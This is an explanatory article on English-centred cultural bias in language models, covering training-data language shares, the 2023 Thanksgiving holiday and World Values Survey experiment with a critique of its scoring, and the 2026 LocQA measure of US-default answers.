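# English-centred cultural dominance in language models: local facts compared with social values

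## How English-heavy training can shape answers in other languages

Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in dozens of languages, but most of the text they learned from is English. One suspected result is cultural dominance, in which a person who writes in another language gets an answer suited to someone in an English-speaking country, usually the United States.

In *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) asked that year's ChatGPT, in Arabic, to list ten public holidays and to say whether obedience matters more than independence in a child. The list included Thanksgiving and the Fourth of July alongside the two Eids. ChatGPT disagreed that obedience matters more, whereas the human reference for Arabic was neutral.

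Both answers lean the same way, but the second isn't obviously a mistake. Thanksgiving is not a public holiday in Egypt or Saudi Arabia, as anyone can check on a government calendar. A holiday is a *cultural fact*, something that varies by place and can be checked, like an emergency number or a school-leaving age. Obedience in children is a *social value*, a view about what is good, right or important, and people differ on such views even within one country. (The 2023 study calls the two "concrete" and "abstract" cultural objects.) For both kinds of question, the suspicion to test is that models have an *English default*, a tendency to answer as if the user lived in an English-speaking country when the question names no country.

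Norms and etiquette fall between local facts and social values. The legal drinking age is a cultural fact, and whether drinking is wrong is a question of social values. Whether a guest can refuse a drink from the host without giving offence involves both. An observer could partly check the custom by recording what guests do at many dinners. But people also judge a guest who breaks the custom as rude, and older and younger people may disagree about how rude. Questions about what people do therefore make an etiquette test more about facts, while questions about what they ought to do make it more about values.

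### Two stages of training

Developers build a chat model in two broad stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. For each passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a word, and the training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make the piece that actually came next slightly more likely. After trillions of such steps, the weights hold a great deal of grammar and fact, along with associations between words. If "public holiday" appears near "Thanksgiving" far more often than near "Eid al-Adha", the weights will reflect that. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, as if it were completing an exam sheet.

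*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and has a set manner. Developers train it on example conversations, then have people or other models judge which of two answers is better, and adjust the weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. The assistant's habit of offering several options and its caution on political questions come largely from this stage. The people who write the examples and judge the answers have their own views, and so do the companies that write the guidelines.

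English-speaking culture can enter a model through both pretraining and post-training. Post-training probably influences factual answers such as the holiday list, as well as opinions such as the one about children. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) compared open models before and after post-training on purely factual questions, and found that the later versions gave more American answers.

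### How much of the text is English

Most developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the public web. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the archive holds over 300 billion pages, adds three to five billion a month, and leaves out anything behind a login, including much of social media.

The English share of the web depends on whether one counts websites or pages. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) lists English as the language of 49.5 percent of websites in mid-August 2026. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated that 35.9 percent of the usable pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 scan were in English alone, 25.0 percent mixed English with another language, and 37.3 percent had no English. They also estimated that 17 percent of the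 pages without English contained text that a model had written or edited, so a new model trained on the non-English web learns partly from the output of older models.

Common Crawl is much less English than the models that grow out of it, because developers filter and add to it. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, set a sample of the archive beside several models whose weights anyone can download:

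| Text | English share | Next-largest language | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl sample | 43.0% | Russian, 9.8% | counted |
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | 89.7% | none above 0.2% among those listed | disclosed by Meta |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | 92.3% | Chinese, 2.6% | estimated |
| Gemma 3 (Google, 2025) | 74.9% | Spanish, 6.2% | estimated |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba, 2025) | 73.4% | Chinese, 22.8% | estimated |

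Only the Llama 2 row comes from the model's developer. For the other models, Takase and Honda had each base model generate 100,000 stretches of text from an empty prompt and ran a language detector over the output. They assumed that a model with an empty prompt produces languages in roughly the same proportions as its training data. They checked the method on Llama 2, where it reproduced the disclosed ranking of languages fairly well (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model). This check tests the order of the languages more than the percentages, so the decimals are not very reliable. Arabic is not among the ten languages listed. In Llama 3.1, Arabic and all the other languages outside the ten together make up an estimated 1.7 percent.

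Developers sometimes deliberately favour English in training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training process for its Olmo models, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its web pipeline drops every document that a classifier does not recognise as English.

The leading laboratories publish almost nothing about the mix of languages in their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure items, 34 of them about training data, computing power and other inputs. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned three or fewer of those 34 points. One item covers the mix of languages in the training text, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists it as "Not disclosed" for OpenAI's o3 model. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, though the index also made several items stricter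 that year. It is safe to assume that the most widely used chat models were trained mostly on English, but without published figures, any link between their English share and their answers has to be inferred from open models.

Some evidence suggests that the amount of training text in a language affects how well a model knows cultural facts. Takase and Honda compared models on Japanese quizzes and on school mathematics in Japanese. Sarashina 2.2, a small Japanese model with 3 billion weights, scored 68.2 on one quiz, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 32 billion, scored 49.9. On the mathematics, Sarashina scored 60.4 and Qwen 76.0. Across all the models tested, scores on general skills in Japanese rose with the total computation spent on training, while scores on Japanese culture rose with the computation spent on Japanese text. By their estimate, Sarashina's training data is about three-quarters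 English, which suggests that a high English share does less harm than a shortage of Japanese. The fit is loose (the trend explains 57 percent of the variation), and the study covers only one language and models that are small by current standards.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a regionally developed Arabic model also outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the HELM Arabic tests, although scores on these tests depend on command of the language as well as local knowledge. These findings do not carry over to social values in any simple way, because a question about obedience, for example, has no correct answer that a model could learn from extra text.

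### Knowing, assuming and endorsing

Suppose an Arabic speaker in Cairo asks a model for a list of holidays, and the list includes Thanksgiving. The model may have no usable record of Egyptian holidays, or it may have one that the question didn't trigger. A tester can't tell which from the list alone, so they have to vary the question.

A *named-country prompt*, such as "List ten public holidays in Egypt," states the country or culture it is about, or where the user lives. It tests whether the model can give local facts. In a *language-only prompt*, the language of the question is the only clue to the user's culture, so the prompt tests which culture the model defaults to. Mor-Lan and colleagues tried both on 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In eleven languages other than English, with no country named, the American answer appeared in about half of the responses.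 Coincidence would account for about a quarter, since countries sometimes share a rule or a number. When the prompt named the country, the stronger models got more than 70 percent of the answers right. The models could therefore give many of the local answers, but when no country was named they often didn't, or they added an unrequested American answer beside the local one.

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by correctly assuming that the user lives in Japan but still getting most local questions wrong. On the Japanese quiz where Sarashina scored 68.2, an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 scored 27.5.

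Values involve a third factor, the view the model endorses as its own. "What share of Egyptians put obedience first?" is a question about a value, but it has a checkable answer that a model may or may not know, whereas "Is obedience more important than independence?" calls for a position. A model could report the Egyptian figure to within a percentage point and still favour independence. That would be disagreement rather than ignorance, as when people know their neighbours' opinions but don't share them.

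When a tester asks a question about values in Arabic without naming a country, and the model answers "independence", that could be the model's own position. It could equally be a guess about what Arabic speakers think or what this user would like to hear, and the reply would read the same in each case. The holiday list doesn't have this problem, because nobody supposes that a model has public holidays of its own. This is the main reason to be careful about treating an American holiday and an American-sounding opinion as measures of the same bias.

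### Why a language is not a culture

Another weakness of language-only prompts is that the language often doesn't identify a country. Mor-Lan and colleagues count 29 countries where French is an official language, including France, Switzerland, Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If someone asks in French what the currency is, the correct answer could be the euro, Swiss franc, gourde or Congolese franc.

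Arabic is an official language in more than twenty states, and their holidays differ. Christmas was on the holiday list along with Thanksgiving, but unlike Thanksgiving it is a public holiday in Lebanon and Jordan. A scorer who treats "Arabic culture" as a single thing will mark Christmas wrong for a user in Beirut who has the day off. Migration complicates scoring further, since an Arabic speaker in Michigan may well get Thanksgiving off. Many people in Lagos or Delhi also write to chat models in English but live far from the culture that the models treat as the default for English.

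When a factual answer depends on the country, a model can ask which country the user means or give the answers for several. Knowing the country helps less with questions about values, because people within a country disagree so much about them.

### The World Values Survey and its map

To say that a model's opinion is closer to American views than to Egyptian ones, researchers need to know what Americans and Egyptians think. Most often they use the *World Values Survey* (WVS), a repeated international survey of beliefs and values. Interviewers ask samples of adults in each country the same questions about topics such as religion, family, trust and politics. Wang and colleagues used the round that ran from 2017 to 2020 in 57 countries. The people whose survey answers are compared with a model's are its *reference population*.

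The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found that many differences between countries fall along two axes, which they used to draw a map. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People toward the traditional end stress religion, ties between parents and children, and deference to authority, so the question about obedience belongs on this axis. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of foreigners and gay people, equality between the sexes, environmental protection, and a say in decisions. Each country's point is the average of its respondents' answers. Sweden is in the top right corner, strongly secular-rational and strongly self-expressive. The English-speaking countries are also on the right but mostly lower down, so a model's answers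 could move far from Egyptian opinion without matching American opinion.

Researchers place a model on the map by giving it the same questions and turning its answers into coordinates, then measure its distance to each country's point. This method is convenient, but it discards a lot of information about how opinions vary within a country. A country where half the people strongly agree with a statement and half strongly disagree gets the same average as one where everyone is neutral. A model that answers "neutral" would match both averages exactly but resemble almost nobody in the first country.

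### Dominance as the social sciences use the word

Distances and holiday counts also measure something narrower than what social scientists usually mean by cultural dominance. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci called it hegemony. He argued that a ruling group dominates when the people it rules accept its outlook as common sense, and that this depends more on schools and newspapers than on force. In the 1970s, media scholars made a related charge of cultural imperialism against American film and television abroad. Their critics answered that audiences in other countries interpreted the programmes in their own way.

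Both sides of that argument treat dominance as a relation between groups of people, in which one group has the power to set the standard and another adopts or resists it. An Arabic answer that mentions Thanksgiving shows that the model's output leans toward English-speaking culture. A test that looks only at output cannot show whether users in Cairo come to see the world differently because of such answers.

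## The 2023 experiment that tested holidays, songs and values together

The Thanksgiving and obedience answers come from an experiment that asked the same models about cultural facts and social values. Wang and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent AI Lab released it in 2023 and presented it at the ACL conference in Bangkok in August 2024. They tested three OpenAI models: text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4. OpenAI has replaced all three several times, so the scores are out of date. The design is still worth examining because Wang and colleagues conclude that English-speaking culture dominates both kinds of answer, and some of their own tables fit that conclusion badly.

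To see what an ordinary user sees, the researchers typed the questions into OpenAI's web pages by hand. They used language-only prompts, which named no country. They also had ChatGPT translate between English and each of the other languages. It did best in French and worst in Korean, but it could handle all of them, so misunderstood questions probably don't explain much of what follows.

### Scoring the lists

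The team tested local facts with the prompt "Please list 10 public holidays for me" and the same request for songs, books, movies, celebrities, heroes, history and mountains. They translated the prompts into ten languages and scored each answer from 0 to 10, with one point for every item that belongs to the culture of the language used. They used Wikipedia to decide where each item belongs. New Year's Day earns a point in every language, but Thanksgiving earns one only in English, because English is an official language in all the countries that Wikipedia lists as celebrating it (the United States, Canada, Grenada, Saint Lucia and Liberia).

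ChatGPT's holiday lists in three languages looked like this:

| Asked in English | Asked in Chinese | Asked in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| New Year's Day | New Year's Day | Christmas |
| Independence Day (4 July) | Valentine's Day | New Year's Day |
| Christmas | Women's Day | Valentine's Day |
| Easter | April Fool's Day | Labour Day (1 May) |
| Labour Day (1 May) | St Patrick's Day | Independence Day (4 July) |
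| Thanksgiving | Thanksgiving | Easter |
| Lunar New Year | Christmas | Eid al-Adha |
| Diwali | Halloween | Eid al-Fitr |
| Bastille Day | Lunar New Year | Thanksgiving |
| Independence Day (again) | Independence Day (4 July) | National Independence Day |
| **Score: 7** | **Score: 3** | **Score: 4** |

The prompt's wording may partly explain the problems with the Chinese list. It asks for public *jieri*, a word that covers festivals as well as days off, so Valentine's Day is a less strange answer than it looks in English. The wording does not explain the Fourth of July. The Japanese prompt, as printed in the paper, contains a Chinese term in simplified characters where a Japanese speaker would write *shukujitsu*.

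Shared holidays also raise the scores. If ChatGPT had given its English list in every language, the list would still have scored 3 for Chinese, the same as the real Chinese list, because it included New Year's Day, Lunar New Year and a Labour Day on 1 May. For French, the English list would have scored about 5, counting Bastille Day, compared with 6 for the real French list.

Averaged over the eight kinds of object, text-davinci-003 scored 3.1 in the non-English languages, ChatGPT 1.4 and GPT-4 1.2. In English they scored 8.8, 7.3 and 7.5. The 1.4 seems to be a mistake. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wang, 2024), the first author's doctoral thesis, lists ChatGPT's scores in nine non-English languages, which average 1.1. A table that looks like an earlier version also includes Hindi, where ChatGPT scored 4.1, and this raises the average to 1.4. The figure was apparently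 not updated when Hindi was dropped.

The average hides big differences between objects. The next table gives the mean over the nine non-English languages, worked out from the scores for each object, with ChatGPT's English score beside it:

| Object | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | ChatGPT in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public holidays | 7.6 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 7 |
| History | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 6 |
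| Books | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 9 |
| Mountains | 4.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 5 |
| Movies | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 9 |
| Heroes | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Songs | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Celebrities | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Songs are the most extreme case. "Bohemian Rhapsody" and "Hotel California" each appear in ChatGPT's lists in eight of the nine languages, and no list contains a local song. But a request for ten songs has no correct answer, unlike a request for public holidays. Many people in Jakarta and Milan listen to Queen, and a user who asks for ten mountains may want Everest. A song's origin is a cultural fact, but whether a model should offer Indonesian songs to anyone who writes in Indonesian is a judgement about what the user wants. Holidays are therefore the fairest of the eight tests, and ChatGPT did least badly on them.

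A low score isn't always a sign of English influence. When asked in Italian for holidays, GPT-4 gave the national days of France, Germany, India, China, Australia, Canada and Brazil along with the Fourth of July, and scored 1. It had evidently interpreted the question as being about holidays around the world. When asked in Arabic, text-davinci-003 produced an "International Health Research Day" and a wrong date for Kuwait's independence, and its Arabic book list credited Mark Twain with a book called *Rules of Honor*. Those answers show poor Arabic or invention, and readers can't tell either from cultural dominance by the score alone.

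### Did newer models do worse?

Wang and colleagues conclude that text-davinci-003 suffers least from cultural dominance and GPT-4 most. The claim about text-davinci-003 holds up reasonably well on facts. Its lead is largest in Chinese and Korean and disappears in Arabic and Russian, but it gave nearly perfect lists of holidays in French, German, Indonesian, Japanese and Italian when the prompt named no country.

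The results don't support the second half of the claim. Over all objects and nine languages, ChatGPT scored 82 points out of a possible 720 and GPT-4 scored 81. When the team repeated the test three times through OpenAI's API, with versions of both models from November 2023, ChatGPT averaged about 1.1 and GPT-4 about 1.0. The score for a single language typically moved by 0.2 to 0.5 between runs, so a gap of 0.1 means very little. In what appears to be an earlier version of the table, GPT-4 scored higher than ChatGPT, 2.6 to 1.4.

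The scoring also contains errors. GPT-4's French song list includes Édith Piaf's "La vie en rose" and three songs by Stromae, a Belgian who sings in French. Its Indonesian list includes a song by the Indonesian band Payung Teduh. Both lists scored 0. Under the authors' own rule, those five songs should have earned five points, which would put GPT-4 slightly ahead of ChatGPT, though a full recheck might find errors in the other direction.

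### Placing values on a map

For social values, the team used six languages: English, Chinese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian. They left out Spanish, French and Portuguese because each is spoken across varied regions and cultures, which is also true of Arabic.

Each model read a statement and chose a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Eighteen statements covered the themes of the WVS. Another 36 came from the Political Coordinates Test, a quiz that places people on one axis from economic left to right and on another from communitarian to liberal. A model's answers in one language then gave a point on each map, and the team measured the straight-line distance from that point to three targets. For a model at (x₁, y₁) and a target at (x₂, y₂), the distance is √[(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²]. The targets were:

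- the people who speak the language in question (the local reference population);
- English speakers;
- the model's own answers in English.

If English-speaking culture does not dominate, a model's Arabic answers should lie closer to Arabic speakers than to either of the English targets. ChatGPT's distances were as follows (a smaller number means closer):

| Language | WVS: local people | WVS: English speakers | WVS: own English answers | Politics: local people | Politics: English speakers | Politics: own English answers |
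|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Arabic | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Russian | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Indonesian | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Hindi | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

On the WVS, ChatGPT's answers in all five languages were much closer to those of English speakers than to those of local people, by 0.10 to 0.39 on average. On the political test, however, its Hindi answers were closer to Hindi speakers (0.13) than to English speakers (0.22), and its Indonesian answers were closer to Indonesians (0.16 against 0.20). The same two exceptions appear for text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. The paper states that the non-English answers are closer to the English results in all cases, which is true only if "English results"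 means the model's own English answers, which were even closer than the local speakers' answers.

Those two English targets measure different things. A model can answer consistently across languages without matching the opinions of English speakers. ChatGPT's English answers on the WVS were 0.19 away from English speakers, further than its Indonesian answers were (0.01). On some statements, it also took a stronger position than English speakers did. On whether homosexuality is never justifiable, the human reference was "disagree" for English, "neutral" for Chinese and "agree" for Arabic, but ChatGPT strongly disagreed in all three languages. This looks more like one liberal answer given to everyone than a typical American answer.

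GPT-4's answers in different languages were more alike than those of the older models. Their average distance from its English answers on the WVS was 0.11, compared with 0.14 for ChatGPT and 0.16 for text-davinci-003. This is the main evidence for the claim that dominance grew, and the paper suggests that OpenAI's safety training, mostly in English, may have caused it. Yet GPT-4 was also closer to local people than ChatGPT was (0.31 against 0.39) in every repeat run, and it had moved further toward them than toward English speakers.

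### Which questionnaire?

The human points on the first map come from the WVS, but the statements that the models rated differ from the survey's questions. *Inglehart's values*, a list of the questions behind the map's two axes, shows how the survey asks about obedience. Interviewers give people a list of qualities that children can learn at home and ask which are especially important, without asking whether obedience matters more than independence. The map uses an index that weighs mentions of obedience and religious faith against mentions of independence and determination. The survey also asks whether people have signed a petition, might sign one or never would. The models instead rated a single statement that combined a fear of reprisals for political activity with a belief that petitions achieve nothing.

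One of the 18 statements, about the importance of "our country" being "respected and feared in the world", is word for word the opening question of IDRlabs' *Civilizational Values Test*, a free online quiz that uses WVS data but is not affiliated with the survey's researchers. Wang and colleagues don't mention the quiz, but the match suggests that their models took some version of it. The second instrument is openly a free IDRlabs quiz, the *Political Coordinates Test*, which is built on political scales "found in Western democracies".

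If so, the distances reflect differences between the two sets of questions as well as differences in values. Even an Egyptian who took the quiz might not land on Egypt's point, because that point comes from other people's answers to other questions. The mismatch affects every language, so it probably can't explain why ChatGPT was so much nearer to English speakers than to Arabic speakers on the WVS. But it makes the exact distances hard to interpret, particularly small ones.

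### Naming the culture

The team then tried two ways to correct ChatGPT's answers. One named the culture at the start of the question ("In the culture of Arabic, ..."), similar to a prompt that names a country. The other asked ChatGPT to consider the culture associated with the language of the question, without naming that culture.

The vaguer version failed. ChatGPT replied that, as an AI language model, it had no specific culture. The average non-English score fell from 1.4 to 1.1, and even the English score fell from 7.3 to 2.0.

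Naming the culture outright raised the non-English score from 1.4 to 9.9. In Chinese, ChatGPT now listed Chinese New Year, the Lantern Festival, Tomb Sweeping Day, the Dragon Boat Festival, Qixi, the Mid-Autumn Festival, the Double Ninth Festival, the Winter Solstice, New Year's Day and National Day. All ten belong to Chinese culture, which is what the score measures. But four of them (Lantern, Qixi, Double Ninth and Winter Solstice) are not days off in mainland China, so a high score does not mean that the answer is correct.

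Naming the culture had a weaker effect on values than on facts. ChatGPT's average distance from local people on the WVS fell from 0.39 to 0.24. As a rough comparison, that is a drop of about 38 percent, while the score for facts closed about 99 percent of its shortfall. It started 8.6 points short of a perfect 10 and gained 8.5.

But zero is an unreasonable target for the distance. When the prompt named English culture, ChatGPT's English answers still lay 0.11 from English speakers, and one can hardly expect it to match Arabic speakers better than that. If 0.11 is the floor, the removable distance is 0.39 − 0.11 = 0.28, and naming the culture removed 0.15 of it, or about 54 percent. One could also aim for what ChatGPT achieved in English with no culture named, a score of 7.3 and a distance of 0.19:

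| Target | Shortfall closed on facts | Distance closed on the WVS |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect result (score 10, distance 0) | 99% | 38% |
| English result with the culture named (10.0 and 0.11) | 99% | 54% |
| English result with no culture named (7.3 and 0.19) | 144% | 75% |

Results are better for facts than for values with every target, so the difference between the two kinds of question is probably real. Its size depends on which target is used, and the data give no basis for choosing one. Because the figure for values ranges from 38 to 75 percent depending on the target, "Naming the culture fixes facts but not values" is too strong a summary.

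In the political test, naming the local culture brought the non-English answers closer to local people (from 0.25 to 0.15), but also closer to English speakers (from 0.20 to 0.11). It is puzzling that an instruction to answer as an Arabic or Hindi speaker would make a model agree more with Americans. Perhaps ChatGPT's answers fell outside the range of all the human groups when no culture was named, and naming any real culture moved them toward the middle.

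### A model trained on more Chinese

To test the link with training data, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with ERNIE Bot, a chat model from the Chinese company Baidu. ERNIE had 260 billion weights, and Baidu trained it on filtered Common Crawl text and four terabytes of Chinese text, in comparable proportions.

On the Chinese lists, ERNIE scored 7.6 and GPT-4 scored 1.8. On the English lists, ERNIE scored 6.0 and GPT-4 scored 7.5. ERNIE's Chinese answers on the World Values Survey were closer to Chinese people's answers than GPT-4's were (a distance of 0.24 against 0.34), but they were closer still to English speakers' answers (0.11). On the political test, ERNIE was closer to Chinese people (0.10) than to English speakers (0.19), while GPT-4 was closer to English speakers (0.17) than to Chinese people (0.28).

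ERNIE, a Chinese company's model trained on far more Chinese text, still gave answers on religion, family and authority that were closer to English-speaking opinion. A shortage of Chinese text is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for the values result.

The comparison is loose because Baidu and OpenAI differ in their post-training, their staff and the laws they work under as well as in their text, and any of these could affect political answers in particular. The study also contains a counterexample on facts. With no country named, text-davinci-003 scored 7.0 in Chinese, almost as high as ERNIE, while ChatGPT scored 1.0. OpenAI built both models on the same GPT-3.5 series, so the share of Chinese in pretraining is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. A difference in post-training is a more likely cause, and controlled experiments on training are a better way to find out.

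### Why facts might be easier to repair

Prompting beat ERNIE on facts but did worse on values, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the knowledge each requires. In their view, facts such as holidays are simple common sense that ChatGPT had already learned across languages, so a short instruction is enough to bring out the right ones. They argue that opinions on values require more knowledge, most of it found in text written in the local language.

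The conclusion about facts is convincing, because ChatGPT could not have gone from 1.4 to 9.9 unless the local items were already in the model. The evidence for the conclusion about values is thin. Prompted ChatGPT and ERNIE tied at 0.24 on the WVS, and that result compares ERNIE's answers in Chinese with ChatGPT's average over five languages. ERNIE was ahead only on the political test (0.10 against 0.15).

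The team also did not check what ChatGPT knew about local opinion. They could have asked it what share of Egyptians think abortion is never justifiable and compared its answer with the survey. An answer far from the survey figure would have supported the knowledge explanation, while a close one would have meant that something else caused the remaining distance.

The wording of the prompt may also have affected the results. "In the culture of Arabic, list ten public holidays" is a clear request, but "In the culture of Arabic, do you agree that abortion is never justifiable?" leaves it unclear whose opinion the model should give. If ChatGPT sometimes gave the local view and sometimes its own, its results would fall partway between the two, which is roughly where they fell. The data fit this explanation and the paper's equally well, and both could be true.

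### A count and a distance

All of this assumes that the two results are comparable, and in several ways they aren't. A list of holidays can be right in many ways, because any ten local holidays earn full marks. The distance has a single target, the average opinion of a population. Few individual Egyptians hold the average Egyptian opinion on 18 statements at once, so most of them would get a worse score on values than on holidays too. (Whether the local average is even the right thing to aim for is a separate argument.)

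Errors can also cancel out on the map, whereas each foreign holiday loses the model one point that it can't regain. Suppose two statements both measure respect for authority, and the local answers are 4 and 2. A model that answers 2 and 4 is wrong by two steps on each, but its average is 3, the same as the local average, so its distance on that axis is zero. A model that answers 4 and 3 is wrong by only one step on one statement, but its average is 3.5, so it ends up further away.

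Total English dominance would also produce different scores on each scale. A model that gave its English answers to everyone would score 0 on songs in most languages but about 3 on Chinese holidays, because some holidays are shared. On the WVS map, a model that perfectly copied English speakers' opinions would be as far from local people as English speakers are, and that distance varies by country. Indonesians may already be closer to English speakers on the map than Russians are, so ChatGPT's distances of 0.29 in Indonesian and 0.45 in Russian don't show that it treated Indonesians better.

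The two halves of the experiment also differ in format, as ChatGPT wrote its lists freely but chose its opinions from five options. *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of social norms in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, suggests that format matters a lot. With no country named, the models favoured Anglophone norms over those of other countries by 22 to 26 percentage points when they wrote freely. When they picked from a set of options, the gap was 11 points for Qwen, 8 for Llama and slightly reversed for Gemma. If ChatGPT behaved similarly, the 2023 design made the English default look worse for facts than for values simply because only the facts called for free writing.

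A fairer comparison would use the same format and scoring unit for both kinds of question. For instance, each question could have one answer typical of the user's country and another typical of the United States, and the researchers could count how often the model gives each.

### Newer models

No published study seems to have rerun the original benchmark, called XCulturalBench in Wang's thesis, on later models, so it is unknown how many songs in Korean or Hindi a current assistant would list. Later studies examine some of the same topics with other tests. For facts, Mor-Lan and colleagues replaced the open lists with questions such as how many public holidays there are or which days make up the weekend, which avoids having to decide whether "Hotel California" is a wrong answer.

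On norms, *The Culture Within* found the same kind of improvement as the 2023 experiment. Naming the country in the prompt cut the Anglophone advantage in free writing by around 70 percent, from over 20 points to between 6 and 7. Telling the models about a relevant value without naming the country left the gap at 20 points or more.

On values, *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measured how far newer models' answers were from those of six countries. The distances use a different scale from the 2023 ones, so only the proportions are comparable. With no culture named, OpenAI's GPT-5 was much closer to the United States (87) than to the next nearest country, India (187). Naming the culture cut its distance from India by 32 percent, from China by 24 percent and from France by 23 percent, but made almost no difference for Japan or Iran. The results for DeepSeek V3.1, from a Chinese company,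 were more erratic. With no culture named, its distance was 52 from the United States and 258 from China. Naming the culture cut its distance from Japan by 61 percent and from China by 30 percent, but increased its distance from France from 153 to 209.

The GPT-5 figures are all below ChatGPT's 38 percent on the WVS in 2023, when both are measured against a target of zero. Different questionnaires and countries could account for the gap, so it isn't evidence that models have become harder to steer. But it does suggest that the weak repair of values wasn't specific to one old model, since GPT-5 presumably knows far more about Japan than ChatGPT did and its answers still hardly changed.

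## Factual questions that name no country

A single fact is easier to score than a list of ten songs. The question "What is the emergency phone number?" has a definite answer in every country, and someone who asks it in Italian most likely needs 112. If the model answers 911, it has defaulted to the United States.

In April 2026, Mor-Lan and colleagues at Google Research released LocQA, a test of 44 questions that name no country. They cover matters such as the currency, the start of the fiscal year, the type of electric plug and the shape of a stop sign. Sixteen bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and looked up the answers for the main countries where people speak each language. That gave 49 "locales" (language-country pairs) and 44 × 49 = 2,156 answers. The translators had to avoid words that would reveal the country. In Hebrew, for example, they used the general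 word for a parliament instead of "Knesset". Arabic is not among the 12 languages, so LocQA can't directly update the Arabic results from 2023.

The team put the questions to 32 models with no other instructions. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify which of the known answers each response presented as correct. People who rechecked 80 of these judgements agreed with 92 percent of them. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, came out in late 2025, so the results describe assistants about a year old.

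### Subtracting the coincidences

Counting American answers isn't enough, because some of them are also right locally. The legal drinking age is 21 in Indonesia as well as in the United States. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore define US bias as a difference:

US bias = observed share of US answers − expected share of US answers

The observed share is the proportion of responses that include the US answer. The expected share is the proportion of local answers that match the US answer.

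Suppose a tester asks ten questions in a language spoken in only one country, and three of the ten local answers match the American ones. A model that always gave the local answer would produce the US answer three times, so its bias would be 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. Without the subtraction, it would seem to have a bias of 0.3 despite making no mistakes. A model that gave the US answer six times would have a bias of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. When several countries share a language, each question adds to the expected count the fraction of those countries whose answer matches the American one. If 5 of 20 Spanish-speaking countries used 911, for instance, that question would add 0.25.

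Across all the models and the 11 languages other than English, the observed share averaged 50 percent and the expected share 26 percent. The average bias was therefore 0.24, about a third of the maximum (1 − 0.26 = 0.74). Falcon 3, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, scored about 0, and xAI's Grok 4 scored highest at 0.42.

A low US bias score may reflect vague answers rather than local knowledge. The judge found none of the answers it was checking for in 18.2 percent of responses, with a range of 5 to 51 percent across models. Models that gave a definite answer more often also tended to have higher US bias (r = 0.80). But the ranking of models changed little when the team counted only responses with an answer (rank correlation 0.81), so vagueness doesn't explain most of the differences between models.

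The US answer got into responses in several ways:

| What the model did | Share of responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added the US answer to the right local one | 17.5% | Asked in Korean for "my" phone code, it gave South Korea's +82 along with the US and Japanese codes |
| Preferred the US answer among several valid ones | 8.7% | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, it gave 911, which is right in Mexico but not in Spain |
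| Substituted the US answer for the local one | 6.5% | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, it gave the date of the American one, 17 September 1787 |
| Explained the local answer by contrast with the US | 1.4% | Asked in Spanish about verb forms, it compared Spanish with English |

The remaining US answers were coincidences. Under this scheme, the 2023 Arabic holiday list, which includes Thanksgiving alongside the two Eids, belongs in the top row. American facts completely replaced local ones in only about one response in fifteen.

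### Less bias on culture than on phone codes?

Mor-Lan and colleagues also split the questions by subject. Some subjects leave far more room for bias than others, so the last column below shows each bias divided by its largest possible value.

| Subject | Observed US answers | Expected | US bias | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and country | 41% | 10% | 0.30 | 34% |
| Language | 69% | 46% | 0.23 | 43% |
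| Holidays and calendar | 67% | 47% | 0.20 | 37% |
| Leisure and culture | 38% | 31% | 0.07 | 10% |
| Law | 59% | 54% | 0.05 | 11% |

The team concludes that culturally grounded topics escape the American default, but its figure of 0.07 for "leisure and culture" is very weak evidence about culture in the everyday sense. The group has only three questions: whether the national football team has ever won the World Cup, how many children the average family has, and what the retirement age is. None of them is about songs, films, books or food, and retirement age could as easily have gone under "state and country". The conclusion would also be surprising because songs and films did worst in the 2023 lists.

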